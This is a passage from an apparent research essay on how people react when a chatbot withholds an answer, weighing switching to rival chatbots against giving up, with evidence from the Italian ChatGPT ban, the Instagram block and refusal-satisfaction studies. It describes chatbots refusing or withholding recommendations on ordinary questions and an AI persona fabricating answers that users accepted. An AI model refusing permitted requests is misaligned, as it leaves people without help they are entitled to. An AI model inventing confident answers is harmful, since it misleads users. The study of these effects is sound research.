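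The test shows that someone who dislikes being sent to a hotline can get a different response by sending the same messages to another app. Dropping the recommendation sooner isn't necessarily less careful, since a person who has refused it three times may stop talking altogether if they hear it a fourth time. The messages were scripted, so the test can't show which approach keeps real people safe.

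Users may not notice if the second chatbot's answer is worse. Nahar and colleagues cite a study of an AI-generated persona that made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no basis for answering, and people accepted more than half of those answers. In Nahar and colleagues' own study, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. A user who switches and gets a confident but false answer might therefore think they were right to switch.

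An occasional refusal may not drive people away. Averaged over all 18 responses, satisfaction was 3.38 out of 5 when the AI never refused and 3.21 when it refused twice and gave reasons. A user would hardly notice that difference over a week unless they compared the systems only on a question that one had refused.

Researchers could measure this directly with browsing records like those of Brown and colleagues. With users' permission, they could check how often people open a rival chatbot, a search engine or a forum within ten minutes of a withheld answer, and how often they do so after an ordinary answer. They would need the comparison because many people routinely check one source against another. They would also need the text of the conversations, since a user who opens a search engine might be following the chatbot's suggestion to look up rents.

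### Why some people switch and others give up

Whether a user substitutes or disengages should depend on how much they need the answer, how likely they think another source is to give it, and how much trouble it would be to ask. As a rough rule, they will switch when

chance of an answer × value of an answer > cost of switching

Suppose the user would spend up to 20 minutes to get a recommendation about the job and thinks there is an 80% chance that another chatbot will give one. Trying it is then worth up to 16 minutes. Pasting the question into a second app takes one minute, so the user switches. If the question makes sense only after half an hour of explaining a family's finances, the same user gives up or keeps pressing the first chatbot. People don't do this arithmetic, but it helps separate three influences that the natural experiments mix together: how much the user wants the answer,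 how likely another source is to give it, and how much effort switching takes.

Even a little extra time and expense can deter most people from using a source. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that before the Instagram block, about 1.7% of internet users in Hong Kong posted on Twitter each day, compared with 0.026% in mainland China, where using it took some time and money. The two places differ in other ways, but a 65-fold gap is hard to explain without the extra trouble. After the block, more than half of Instagram's users in mainland China accepted that trouble to keep a service they were used to. This suggests that a chatbot that stops giving verdicts will lose more users to rivals than one that never gave them. Reactance theory predicts the same, though habit alone would be enough to explain what Instagram's users did.

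Much of the effort of switching chatbots is in explaining the problem again. A user who has answered six clarifying questions, or whose chatbot remembers a year of conversations, loses more by leaving than one who has typed a single line. Clarifying questions may therefore keep people partly because starting over is tedious, and a developer could mistake their staying for satisfaction. Employers can also make switching harder. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit circumvention tools on their devices, and an employee with only one approved chatbot is similarly restricted.

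People with a deadline are probably more likely to switch to another source, because they need the answer sooner. A user who must reply to an employer by Friday has more reason to switch than someone idly wondering about a move next year, who loses nothing by dropping the question. This is a prediction, because none of the natural experiments measured how urgently people needed the service.

People who can't think of another source see almost no chance of getting an answer, so they give up however much they want one. The adult-site results suggest that people mostly consider sources they already know. A chatbot that withholds a recommendation can help by naming somewhere else to ask, such as a careers adviser. A user who would have given up or tried a worse source may then follow the suggestion. This works only if the adviser is also easy to reach, because users are unlikely to wait three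 weeks for an appointment when a free chatbot answers in seconds.

### How far a ban resembles one withheld answer

A ban probably provokes more searching for alternatives than a single withheld answer does. Italians lost ChatGPT for everything from debugging to recipes, so a replacement would be useful many times over. A user whose chatbot won't say whether to take a job can still have it compare the two salaries and draft the reply to the employer. They can also reword the question, which isn't possible when the whole website is blocked. Bans are also reported in the news, so people who would never have thought of an alternative hear about one from others in the same position. This presumably happened to some Miami households before they smuggled in detergent.

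In other respects, the bans understate how easily people would switch to another chatbot when one withholds an answer. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, its main rivals were only weeks old, and many users had probably never tried them. People can now choose among several capable chatbots, most with free versions, and asking another one takes less effort than getting around a national block. It also breaks no rules, except in workplaces and schools that forbid it.

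The bans also closed services that people wanted for their own sake. An Instagram user's friends and photographs were on Instagram, so another photo app was a poor substitute, and people who kept visiting adult sites still spent most of that time on the same sites as before. Someone who asks a chatbot about a job wants a recommendation and may not care which chatbot gives it. Among users who don't give up, a larger share should therefore switch, and a smaller share persist with the original source, than in these studies. People who treat a chatbot as a friend are the likely exception, because they would lose a relationship by leaving and may put up with many withheld answers first.
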